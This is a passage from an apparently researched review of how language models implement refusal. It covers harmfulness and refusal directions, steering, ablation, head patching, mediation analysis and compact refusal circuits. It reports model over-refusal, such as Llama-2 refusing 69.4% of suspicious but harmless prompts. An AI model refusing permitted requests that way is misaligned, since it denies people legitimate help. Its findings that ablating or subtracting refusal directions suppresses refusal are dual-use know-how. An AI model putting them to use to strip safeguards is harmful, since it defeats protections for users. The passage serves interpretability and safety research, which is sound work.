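Zhao and colleagues tested the last column of the table directly. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at two positions, the last token of the request and the last post-instruction token. They had noticed that all three models refused fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens were missing, even though the whole request was still there. This suggested to them that models register harmfulness by the end of the request and form the refusal at the template tokens. (Yeo and colleagues saw a similar drop, but attributed it to the unfamiliar input.)

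Most prompts cannot test this idea, because harmfulness and refusal coincide. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For each activation h they calculated

s = cos(h, average refused harmful request) − cos(h, average accepted harmless request).

A positive score means that the activation lies closer to those of the refused harmful requests. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly had positive scores and refused harmless ones negative scores, so the scores reflected whether the request was harmful. At the last post-instruction token, the signs reversed for both groups, and the scores reflected whether the model refused. In Llama-2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

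Similar wording could explain part of the pattern. The refused harmless prompts and some of the accepted harmless prompts used for comparison came from XSTest, so a model would represent the two groups similarly even if it ignored harm. But similar wording cannot explain why the same prompts change sides a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues then extracted a direction at each position by difference in means. The harmfulness direction comes from the end of the request, as before. The refusal direction contrasts refused with accepted requests at the last post-instruction token. Both contrasts drew mainly on harmful requests that the models refused and harmless ones that they accepted. The directions therefore differ mainly in token position, and the evidence for naming them "harmfulness" and "refusal" comes from the experiments that follow.

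The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one to harmless requests made the models refuse. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of the requests at its best layer, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100% at its best layer. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models base refusal on the harmfulness signal but sometimes need more than that to refuse.

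### The reply-inversion task

If both vectors cause refusal, a test has to separate judging a request harmful from declining it. To do this, Zhao and colleagues described what a user wanted and asked the model "Could this user prompt cause harm?", with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model therefore has to report harm with a word that usually begins a compliant answer, and harmlessness with a word that resembles a refusal.

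| What the added direction represents | Effect on an ordinary harmless request | Effect on the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | The model refuses | "No" changes to "Certainly" |
| A tendency to refuse | The model refuses | The answer stays "No" |

The results in Qwen2 matched these predictions. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed answers from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern with other wordings of the question and in Llama-3.

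An answer that stays at "No" is weak evidence, because a vector with no influence would give the same result. Subtraction is more informative. Subtracting the refusal direction made "Certainly" more likely when the request was harmless. If the direction represented harmfulness, subtracting it should have made the model more confident that the request was harmless, and therefore more likely to answer "No". The result is what we would expect if the direction controls whether the model begins with a negative or an affirmative word.

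The harmfulness direction made refusal of ordinary requests more likely but made "No" less likely in the inverted task. A vector that merely made refusal words more likely would have raised both, so that effect alone cannot explain the results.

Further experiments in Qwen2 suggest that there is more than one harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate one for each category of harm and subtracted each from requests involving hate, harassment or violence. Each figure is for the most effective layer:

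| Category that supplied the harmfulness direction | Share of answers that were "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |

The refusal directions differed less between categories than the harmfulness directions did. For hate, harassment and violence, the refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.89 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness direction. This fits the proposal that a model represents different kinds of harm differently but refuses them in much the same way. The vector for political campaigning in the table is a partial control, since it came from the same procedure and had much less effect. However, it may have been shorter, which would reduce its effect whatever its direction.

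### Where the researchers added the vectors

The two interventions in the reply-inversion task differed in token position as well as direction. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, so that it would affect only the model's representation of the request. The refusal direction had almost no effect at those positions, so they added it to every input token, including the last one before the answer.

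| Direction | Tokens before the question only | All input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Changes the judgment | No result reported for this task |
| Refusal | Almost no effect | Pushes the answer towards "No" when added, "Certainly" when subtracted |

The main comparison is therefore between the top-left and bottom-right cells. Part of the difference could come from position, because a vector at the last token can act directly on the choice of next word. Comparing the directions within the left-hand column is fairer, and they do behave differently there. But a direction extracted at the template tokens may be ineffective at other positions.

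Zhao and colleagues held more of these factors constant in another experiment. They took the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several neighbouring token positions and added each resulting vector before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama-3, the vector from the last token of the request changed the most answers. This supports their choice of position but does not show that the vector represents only harmfulness.

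The most important missing comparison is steering with random vectors of the same length, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. Many of the successes are changes from one of two permitted answers to the other. A vector that damaged the model's processing of the request could also change "No" to "Certainly" without making the request seem harmful, and random vectors would show how often this happens.

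### A check with random directions

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply-inversion test in 2026 on two different models. Adding a harm direction changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a further run on Llama, Reblitz-Richardson gave every vector the same length and included random directions for comparison. The harm direction changed no replies in this run and pushed the model slightly towards judging the requests safe. Reblitz-Richardson therefore withdrew the causal claim for Llama and based it on the Qwen result.

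The Llama-3.1 failure shows that a flip rate of 23% can disappear under a stricter comparison, which the original Llama-3 experiment did not include. It does not refute the 2025 finding in Llama-3-8B, because that is an earlier model and received vectors of a different length. The Qwen result is harder to assess, because Reblitz-Richardson keeps it without describing a matched-norm run for that model. The best evidence that a harmfulness direction changes a model's judgment therefore comes from two Qwen models, neither of which has a reported random-direction control.

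This uncertainty affects what we can conclude about what the harmfulness direction represents more than whether the two directions are separate. Subtracting the refusal direction makes "Certainly" more likely, and that finding does not depend on the harmfulness direction. It is also harder to attribute to general damage, because adding and subtracting the same vector have opposite effects on the answer.

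### Several directions that control refusal

Other researchers have questioned whether refusal depends on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal using gradient-based optimisation instead of averaging activations. They found several, along with what they call concept cones. A cone consists of every weighted sum of a few basis vectors in which no weight is negative. With two basis vectors it is a wedge, and any direction inside the wedge can control refusal.

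Wollschläger and colleagues also argue that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent. In the MLP neuron example at the end of the previous section, ablating the harm direction changes later activity along the orthogonal refusal direction. They call two directions representationally independent only if ablating either one leaves the model's activity along the other unchanged at every layer. They report refusal directions that meet this stricter condition and conclude that several distinct mechanisms can produce refusal.

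Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, approached the question by widening the range of refusals. Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities, or that treat them as human. The researchers sorted such cases, together with several kinds of safety refusal, into 11 categories. For each one they contrasted at least 32 prompts that call for a refusal or similar response with as many ordinary prompts, just before the answer. The directions differed considerably:

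| First category | Second category | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Help with crime | 0.92 |
| Help with crime | Over-refusal | 0.72 |
| General safety | Over-refusal | 0.63 |
| General safety | Treating the model as human | 0.23 |
| General safety | Incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal | Incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The over-refusal direction is especially relevant to what a refusal direction encodes because it comes from contrasting two groups of harmless prompts, only one of which looks alarming. It still resembles the directions from harmful requests, with cosines of 0.63 and 0.72. Since neither group is harmful, the resemblance must come from alarming wording, a mistaken impression of harm, or the tendency to refuse that such prompts produce.

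To compare the directions' effects, Joad and colleagues built a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The unmodified model refused half of each. They steered Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B along every direction. All the directions raised refusal of harmful and benign prompts together, although the models responded more gradually to directions from non-safety categories. At high strength, even the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma refuse all the harmful prompts and 97% of the benign ones. Llama refused 88% and 85%, respectively.

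The choice of direction affected how the model refused more than whether it refused. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it was not a person. Directions from safety datasets produced warnings about illegality and harm. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single shared control over whether the model refuses, but differ in the style of refusal they produce.

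Several effective directions could produce this result while all acting through a single variable. Each direction might combine a shared refusal component with a private component unrelated to the others. If the shared component is equally large in two directions, a cosine of 0.5 between them means that its length is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 of each vector's length. At a cosine of 0.13, the fraction is still about 0.36. Steering strongly along any of the directions would then add a good deal of the shared component, and once the model refuses nearly every prompt, differences between the directions are hard to see.

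The directions differ more clearly when they are ablated than when they are added. In Gemma, ablating the safety directions suppressed most refusals, while ablating those from non-safety categories left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50%. Adding a direction can therefore cause refusal even when the model's usual safety refusals depend on it only partly. In Llama-3.1, ablating a safety direction again had little effect on refusal, which Joad and colleagues attribute to redundant paths.

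### How a patch can open a dormant route

Intervening on a direction can control a behaviour even when the model does not normally use that direction to produce it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how this happens when researchers patch along a direction.

Suppose a hypothetical model component has only two numbers in its activation. The first is 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would cause refusal if it rose, but it is 0 on every prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Neither number affects refusal on any prompt, so the component has no role in it.

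Now patch from the harmful prompt into the harmless one along the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2):

1. The harmful activation is (1, 0), and its component along v is 1/√2.
2. The harmless activation is (−1, 0), and its component along v is −1/√2.
3. The difference between the components is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1).
4. The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number has risen from 0 to 1, and the model refuses. The prompts differ in the disconnected number, and patching along the diagonal converted that difference into a change in the dormant number. Patching either number alone would not have changed the model's behavior. Neither would patching both, because replacing the whole activation gives (1, 0), which leaves the dormant number at zero.

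Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used an optimisation method to find a single direction inside an MLP that would make the model choose the wrong name. An MLP there has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. They compared this direction with one from the residual stream. In their measure, 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name:

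| What they patched | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| One optimised direction | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, although patching the whole activation had almost none. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's trained weights with random numbers, the optimisation still found a direction, and its effect was stronger.

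The same numbers could also arise if an MLP contained two real signals that normally cancel, because patching one of them would then reveal a route that the model does use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are mathematically equivalent in their simplest example. They consider cancelling signals implausible in real models, because their results would require such pairs in almost every MLP between two communicating components.

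### Why the residual stream is less exposed

Most refusal directions come from the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely. The illusion requires a direction that varies between prompts but has no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after the layer in question and found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected. For the right-hand column above, they therefore counted a direction as disconnected if it had no effect on the three main name-copying heads. The residual stream is also a bottleneck, because an earlier component at the same token position can influence later layers only through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP through the stream.

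The bottleneck covers only one token position. If a refusal experiment patches a single template token, attention heads in later layers can still carry information from the request to the point where the answer begins.

Steering can also activate a dormant direction, and it needs no disconnected part to do so because the researcher supplies the change. In the two-number example, adding (0, 1) to the harmless activation causes refusal. A difference-in-means vector gives some protection against this. In the example that vector is (2, 0), and its second number, the dormant one, is zero, so adding it has no effect. Directions that researchers find by optimising for refusal lack this protection, so the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues are weaker evidence about how models normally refuse.

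The protection applies only when the difference is added at the token position and strength at which it occurs naturally. Arditi and colleagues computed their vector at one token position and added it at its original strength to every position. At the other positions, it may have produced activations that no real prompt produces.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the normal route to refusal

A direction can be necessary for refusal even if its component is the same on harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose the component is 10 on every prompt, and later layers cannot produce a refusal without it. Ablation would then abolish refusal, but the NIE and the PIE would both be zero, because M(a) and M(a′) are equal. A difference-in-means direction does differ between the two groups, but ablating it also removes the part of the component that they share. If the average component is 5 on harmful prompts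 and 1 on harmless ones, ablation removes 5 from a typical harmful prompt, and only 4 of that distinguishes it from a typical harmless one.

Whether adding a direction is sufficient to cause refusal depends on how much of it is added. Suppose the component along the direction is 0 on harmless prompts and 4 on harmful ones, and that with everything else at its harmless value, the model refuses only when the component is above 10. Steering by 12 causes refusal, but patching in the natural value of 4 does not, so the pure indirect effect (PIE) is zero even though the direction looks sufficient. Joad and colleagues steered some models to near saturation, so their results are more open to this objection than those of Arditi and colleagues.

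A direction that passes both tests at natural strength may still carry only the refusal decision, just as a late-layer patch can. Arditi and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with all four causal graphs. They found a variable that mediates refusal in many models, but their result doesn't show whether harmfulness or wording normally sets that variable.

In steering experiments, Zhao and colleagues raised activation along the harmfulness direction without changing the wording, and refusal rose. If the direction represents harmfulness, this is some evidence against graph (b), in which wording acts directly, and graph (d), in which harmfulness and refusal only share a cause. The evidence is strongest for Llama-3, which refused up to 94% of harmless requests when steered, but the failed check in Llama-3.1 makes it less certain what such a direction represents in the Llama family.

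Graphs (a) and (c) both predict this result. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the wording while holding harmfulness at its original value.

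## Patching attention heads and MLPs between matched prompts

A refusal direction summarises what many attention heads and MLPs have written to the residual stream. Patching those components one at a time or in small groups can show which write the refusal signal and which respond to it. The meaning of a result depends heavily on how the researchers matched the prompts.

### Six attention heads in Llama-2

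Before their study of 13 models, Arditi and colleagues looked for the components behind refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat. They wrote 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...". Half named a dangerous object, such as a bomb or a gun, and half named a harmless one, such as a pie or a teddy bear. Using the same sentence kept the grammar constant, and padding at the start of the prompts put the last token of every object's name at the same position. They measured refusal as the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure".

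They copied the residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones, at one layer and token position at a time. Three regions had large effects:

| Token position | Layers | Likely reason for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Early | The patch replaces "pie" with "bomb" |
| The last token before the answer | Late | The patch carries over a refusal that the model is about to write |
| A bracket in the template marker that ends the user's turn | 5 to 15 | The patch carries a signal related to refusal that has already moved on from the object |

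Surprisingly, patching at the bracket at layer 9 made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, but its reply was still about pies. Most of the signal at the bracket came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Patching only six of these heads changed the reply, although the refusal became explicit only when Arditi and colleagues doubled the heads' contribution.

They proposed that the model represents a task and its harmfulness separately. In their account, early and middle layers compute harmfulness from the task, and later layers use both to write the answer. A patch could then make the model treat a request about a pie as dangerous while still representing it as a request about a pie.

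The replies support part of this hypothesis, since they show that the patch did not simply swap one object for another. But a signal that encoded only "decline" would also have left the topic intact, and the model could have made up a reason. One refusal warned that food instructions can promote unhealthy eating habits, but this is no better evidence that the model perceived harm than the earlier refusal to discuss yoga. The depth of the signal is slightly more informative. Zhao and colleagues later found that activations at Llama-2's last post-instruction token reflected refusal only in the later layers, so a signal in layers 5 to 15 at an earlier template token may precede the decision.

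Arditi and colleagues also tried suppressing the six heads on harmful requests, and the model still refused strongly. They concluded that the heads are sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary, because other pathways can also cause it. This is the OR structure from the worked example, in which denoising has a large effect and noising has none.

Subtracting the heads' average refusal signal from the residual stream did suppress refusal. This is compatible with the previous result because other heads can still write a similar signal when six heads are disabled, whereas subtracting a vector from the residual stream offsets that signal whichever component wrote it.

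The experiment covered one kind of harm, dangerous objects, in one sentence template. Preliminary tests with other templates gave similar results, and four of the heads recurred in all of them.

### Detection heads and refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for a chain in which some attention heads detect the harmful part of a request and later heads produce refusal in response. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ by one word. In one pair, the user asks how to make a bomb from everyday items in the first prompt and a model from everyday items in the second.

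To find what they call harmful detection heads, they compared attention weights. When an attention head computes its output at the last token of the prompt, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from there. The score for each head is

detection score = average over pairs of (weight on the harmful word − weight on the neutral word).

A head that gives "bomb" a weight of 0.30 and "model" a weight of 0.05 would score 0.25 on that pair.

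Chu and colleagues identified refusal heads from the model's replies. For each pair of harmful and neutral prompts, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each reply and subtracted the neutral average from the harmful one. The mean of these differences at each layer is that layer's refusal direction. A head's refusal score is the average dot product between this direction and the head's output while the model answers harmful prompts. They typically selected the top 3% of heads on each score. They also applied the refusal score to individual MLP neurons and called the top 1% safety neurons.

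Setting the detection heads to zero reduced how much the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. In a second experiment, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts of a pair and measured how far the refusal heads' contribution moved towards its value on the other prompt:

| Model | Neutral outputs in the harmful run (noising) | Harmful outputs in the neutral run (denoising) |
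|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

Chu and colleagues conclude that the detection heads drive the refusal heads, rather than both merely responding to a common cause. The reasoning is sound for the share of the gap that the swap accounts for. Everything upstream of the detection heads stays the same during the swap, so any change in the refusal heads must result from the detection heads' new outputs. In five models, however, 65 to 80% of the gap remains after noising. Much of that remainder could still come from a common cause or from harm-related information that reaches the refusal heads by other routes.

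In every model, denoising explains more of the gap than noising, so the interaction term is negative. The detection heads have a larger effect when the rest of the model is processing a neutral prompt. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because on a harmful prompt other components also carry information about the harm and can sustain the refusal heads' output when the detection heads receive neutral values.

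Llama 3 may be an extreme case. Chu and colleagues suggest that its pathway from detection to refusal is more diffuse, or partly bypasses the heads they selected. They also report a much smaller gap between harmful and neutral prompts in this model. Both percentages are calculated by dividing by that gap, so they are less reliable than those for the other five models.

### Word and harm in one-word pairs

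Changing "bomb" to "model" makes the request harmless, but it also changes the word and the topic. A head gets a higher detection score if it gives more weight to the changed word in the harmful prompt. Such a head could be responding to harm, to weapons vocabulary, or to nouns that are unusual in a sentence about everyday items.

The swap has the same problem, because it transfers whatever the heads copied from the word. Suppose the selected heads pass on only the word's identity, and later layers classify a bomb as dangerous. Swapping the selected heads' outputs would still affect the refusal heads, even though those selected heads had not detected harmfulness. The experiment therefore supports a causal link between the two groups of heads, but it does not show that the link carries a representation of harmfulness.

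Random subsampling cannot reveal this problem, because harm and wording change together in all 51 pairs, so every subset contains the same confound. Chu and colleagues repeated their selection on random subsets with 80% of the pairs and got mostly the same refusal heads and safety neurons. They do not report how stable the detection heads were.

The outcome also measures refusal only indirectly. Chu and colleagues chose the refusal heads because they write along the refusal direction, then used the same direction to measure the effect of the swap. That direction is the difference between refusals and neutral replies. A refusal of a bomb request contains an apology and perhaps a warning about explosives, while the neutral reply contains instructions for building a model. A larger projection may mean that the model is closer to refusing, or it may reflect some other difference between the replies.

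Chu and colleagues tested whether the heads respond to alarming wording in harmless requests. They measured how much the detection heads and refusal heads contributed to the refusal direction at the last prompt token, using harmful requests, suspicious-looking but harmless requests from OR-Bench, neutral requests, and difficult questions. The heads contributed little on the difficult questions, so they do not simply respond to difficulty.

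| Model | Heads | Harmful | Suspicious but harmless | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Detection | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 0.235 | 0.145 | 0.148 |
| Guanaco-7B | Detection | 0.112 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Guanaco-7B | Refusal | 0.425 | 0.173 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3-4B | Detection | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-4B | Refusal | 0.976 | 0.356 | 0.259 |

The detection heads respond far more to harmful requests than to suspicious harmless ones. Chu and colleagues take this as evidence that surface toxicity does not explain the response. It is the study's best evidence for this, but it is not conclusive, because the harmful and harmless requests come from different datasets and differ in many ways besides harm.

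In a separate test, Llama-2 refused 69.4% of 1,000 suspicious but harmless prompts from an OR-Bench collection, yet the refusal heads contributed no more on such prompts than on neutral ones. The two tests may have used different prompts, but only a large difference between the samples would explain the mismatch. Either Llama-2 refuses these prompts by a route that avoids the selected heads, or the heads' contribution at the last prompt token is a poor measure of whether the model will refuse. If there is a separate route, wording may affect refusal through it, and the swap would not detect that effect.

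Chu and colleagues also measured the effect on replies by permanently strengthening the selected components. Across the six models, the share of safe replies to one type of adversarial prompt rose from 43.2% to 69.7% on average. Refusals of suspicious but harmless prompts rose in five models, most of all in Mistral (from 31.6% to 48.3%), and fell slightly in Llama-2. The components can therefore influence what the model says, but these results do not measure how much of an ordinary refusal passes through them. Doubling a head's output can give it values that it never takes on real prompts, and the safety gains disappeared when the heads were scaled more strongly, perhaps because this damaged the models.

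### Restoring later MLPs

A researcher can test whether one component acts through another by patching the earlier component and preventing the later one from responding. Weng and colleagues used this test because their earlier measurements had suggested that later MLPs turn the harmfulness information in attention updates into refusal.

They first patched one layer at a time at the position just before the answer, in 31 configurations, each a model with reasoning on or off. Replacing an attention update with its value from the other prompt moved the final refusal evidence (their score for refusal tokens relative to compliance tokens) in the expected direction. The MLP in the same layer responded only weakly, so if MLPs carry the effect of attention, those in later layers must carry most of it.

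The main experiment compares three conditions for each pair of prompts:

1. The model runs normally, giving a refusal score S₀.
2. Several attention layers receive their updates from the other prompt, and all later layers respond normally. This gives S₁.
3. The attention layers receive the same updates, but selected later MLPs keep the outputs they had in the normal run. This gives S₂.

The total effect of the attention patch is S₁ − S₀. Restoring the MLPs removes S₁ − S₂ of this effect and leaves S₂ − S₀. Suppose that on a harmless prompt S₀ = −4, S₁ = 0 and S₂ = −3. The attention patch raises the refusal score by 4, and restoring the MLPs removes 3 of this, or 75%. The remaining 1 reaches the output through paths that bypass those MLPs.

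In this mediation analysis, the attention patch is the treatment, the MLP outputs are the mediator, and the third condition gives the mixed outcome Y(a, M(a′)). The part of the patch's effect that disappears when the selected MLPs are restored is therefore its natural indirect effect through those MLPs. If the MLPs did not respond to the patch, restoring them would change nothing.

For Weng and colleagues, restoration blocked much of the effect in three of the four models with reasoning switched off. As a control, they restored an equal number of randomly chosen MLP layers after the patched attention layers:

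| Model and direction of patch | Blocked by selected MLPs | Blocked by random later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful into harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful into harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmless into harmful | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma4-12B, harmful into harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma4-12B, harmless into harmful | 87% | 84% |

The attention patch had no clear effect in the opposite direction in Llama-3.1, so there was nothing to block. In the fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, the selected MLPs blocked only 19% and 11% of the patch's effect.

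The selected MLPs did better than the random ones in every row, but in Gemma4 the difference is small. The results support a general role for later MLPs more than a special role for the layers that Weng and colleagues chose. There was only one random set per model, and it could include some of the selected layers. Even without overlap, two sets of MLPs could each block most of an effect that passes through them in sequence, so the percentages cannot be added together as separate shares of the effect.

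As another control, Weng and colleagues tested whether restoring any later component would work equally well. Using 50 new pairs per model, they restored either MLPs or attention in the same later layers. Restoring MLPs clearly worked better in all three models, removing 27% of the effect in Llama-3.1, 79% in Qwen3 and 83% in Gemma4. Restoring attention removed 19% in Gemma4 and increased the effect in the other two. The 27% for Llama-3.1 is much lower than the 64% in the main experiment, which used different layers and did not pool the two patch directions, so the size of the effect depends considerably on such choices.

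Weng and colleagues also generated full replies and had another language model label them as refusals or compliance. These are the numbers of refusals on 100 harmless requests, with reasoning off:

| Model | Normal run | Attention from the harmful prompt | The same, with MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

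In Qwen3 and Gemma4, the attention patch produced many new refusals, and restoring the MLPs removed nearly all of them. This change in refusals is stronger evidence than a change in token scores or in a projection. The patch had less effect in the opposite direction. With attention patched in from harmless prompts, the models answered at most 18 more of the 100 harmful requests.

With reasoning switched on, the attention patch changed almost no decisions in any of the three models tested this way. The patch affects only the token just before the answer, after the model has written out its reasoning. Later layers can still attend to that text, so the reasoning may already have settled whether the model refuses.

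Restoration shows which path the patch's effect takes through the model, but not what information the patched attention output contains. Restoring the later MLPs will block the effect even if they respond to the word "bomb" rather than to a representation of danger.

### A mediation analysis with a different outcome

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied causal mediation analysis to layers, attention blocks, MLPs and small groups of neurons in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. Their prompt pairs resemble those of Chu and colleagues. One asks for a tutorial on making a bomb or a book. They ran the model on the harmful prompt, replaced a component's activations with those from the harmless prompt, and calculated

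indirect effect = distance(harmful, harmless) − distance(patched, harmless).

Each term is the distance between two probability distributions over the next token, calculated by adding up the absolute differences in probability across all tokens in the vocabulary. A positive indirect effect means that the patch moved the model's predictions closer to those on the harmless prompt.

This outcome differs from refusal, as an invented example with three possible tokens shows:

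| Run | Refusal token | Compliance token | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Patched | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The patch lowers the probability of the refusal token from 0.8 to 0.1, but the indirect effect is zero because the patched distribution is 1.4 away from the harmless one, the same distance as the harmful distribution. A patch can also have a positive effect without changing refusal, by making the model's predictions fit the topic of books better.

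Ganguli and Moraffah found the largest positive effects in late layers, especially in their MLPs, and effects near zero for most attention blocks. They conclude that harmful generation arises mainly from failures in late MLPs. Late MLPs also had strong effects in the restoration experiment, but they help determine the next token on all kinds of prompts. Comparing two harmless requests, such as tutorials on making a book and a cake, would show how much of the effect is related to harm.

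The detailed results for the bomb and book pair make the connection with refusal more doubtful. Before patching, the most probable token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the fragment "calor". Patching the layer with the largest effect in this example changed it to "shelter". Neither token is a natural way to begin a refusal or a tutorial.

Ganguli and Moraffah also describe replacing all of a layer's hidden states with their harmless values, and report a negative effect in the last layer of every model. They interpret this as a sign of a gate that receives a refusal signal from earlier layers. But if a patch replaces the whole residual stream at every token position, the model must produce exactly its harmless prediction, because later computation depends only on the patched values. The effect would be as large as possible, whichever layer was patched. A negative value suggests that the intervention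 changed something else, or that activations ended up at the wrong positions. It needs to be explained before it can support their conclusion about a gate.

### Compact circuits and distributed contributions

Some researchers report that a tiny part of a model is responsible for refusal, while others find that dozens of heads contribute. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report some of the smallest circuits (subsets of a model's components and the connections between them), with under 1% of the parameters in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They worked mainly with pretrained models, which already refuse some harmful requests before any safety training.

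Yu and colleagues used optimisation to find the circuits, whose units are rows of the MLP weight matrices, like those in the audit of neuron selectors. They searched for a small set of rows that produces refusals when the other rows are switched off, and whose removal stops the model from refusing. They left all the attention heads intact, so "under 1%" describes only the selected MLP rows, not everything the model needs in order to refuse.

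With only the selected MLP rows active, all three models refused all 50 harmful test requests, while the unmodified models had refused between 16% and 48%. But Yu and colleagues report no results for the isolated circuits on harmless requests. A model with over 99% of its MLP rows switched off may have lost most of its other abilities, and one that refused every prompt would also score 100%. The test therefore shows that the circuit can produce refusals, but not that it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

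Removing the circuit brought refusal of harmful requests below 1% in all three models. Removing the same number of random rows lowered refusal from 55% to 38% in Llama and from 61% to 23% in Qwen, and raised it slightly in Mistral. The choice of rows clearly matters, but general damage probably accounts for a good part of the effect in Qwen. The method also searches for rows whose removal prevents refusal, and these need not be the rows that normally respond to harm. The same concern applies to directions found by optimisation.

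Independent searches in the same Llama-3 model produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.26, measured as the number of rows in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits made of randomly chosen rows would have an overlap well below 0.01, so these circuits have a substantial common core. Most rows still differ, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly.

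They also updated only the circuit's rows during safety training, which gave lower rates of harmful compliance than updating the same number of random rows (5.5% against 20.3% in Llama-3, for example). Updating random rows also helped, since the untrained model's rate was about 50%. Safety training can evidently build refusal in many places, although some are better than others.

Reblitz-Richardson measured how individual heads contribute to refusal in the chat version of OLMo-3 and found that no small set accounted for it. One head in layer 16 had the largest share of the specificity score, at 11.7%. The top ten heads accounted for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model writes at the decision position. None of the ten leading heads appeared simply to copy a harm signal there. Contributions were similarly distributed in Llama-3.1, where MLPs supplied 30%.

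These results are compatible with the small circuits found by Yu and colleagues, although the models and components differ. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a refusal score on harmful prompts, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 3. Any of the 210 sets of four heads is then sufficient for refusal, and two such sets may have no heads in common. Each head supplies only a tenth of the normal total, and removing any one head changes no decisions. Searching for the smallest sufficient set would therefore yield a compact circuit of four heads, even though measuring normal contributions would show a mechanism distributed across all ten.

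The size of a circuit therefore depends on the question being studied. The small circuits indicate how little of an MLP a model needs to produce refusals under artificial conditions, while the OLMo-3 measurements come closer to describing how the intact model produces them.

### Self-repair and backup heads

In the ten-head example, the remaining heads don't change their output, but in real models other components may change theirs to compensate for a missing one. Researchers call this self-repair. They call an attention head that compensates in this way a backup head, and GPT-2's indirect-object circuit has some.

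Suppose head A normally adds 2 to the refusal logit difference, and a later head B adds 0.2. When a researcher ablates A, B's contribution rises to 1.6. The observed effect is then

2 lost from A − 1.4 gained from B = 0.6.

The measured effect is only 30% of A's normal contribution. If B rose to 2.2 instead, ablating A would have no effect, even though A contributed ten times as much as B in the normal run.

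A backup head can work this way if it responds to the same information as A but writes less when A's output is already in the residual stream. Heads that normally oppose refusal can have a similar effect if their output depends on how strong the refusal signal is, because they will oppose it less when A is missing.

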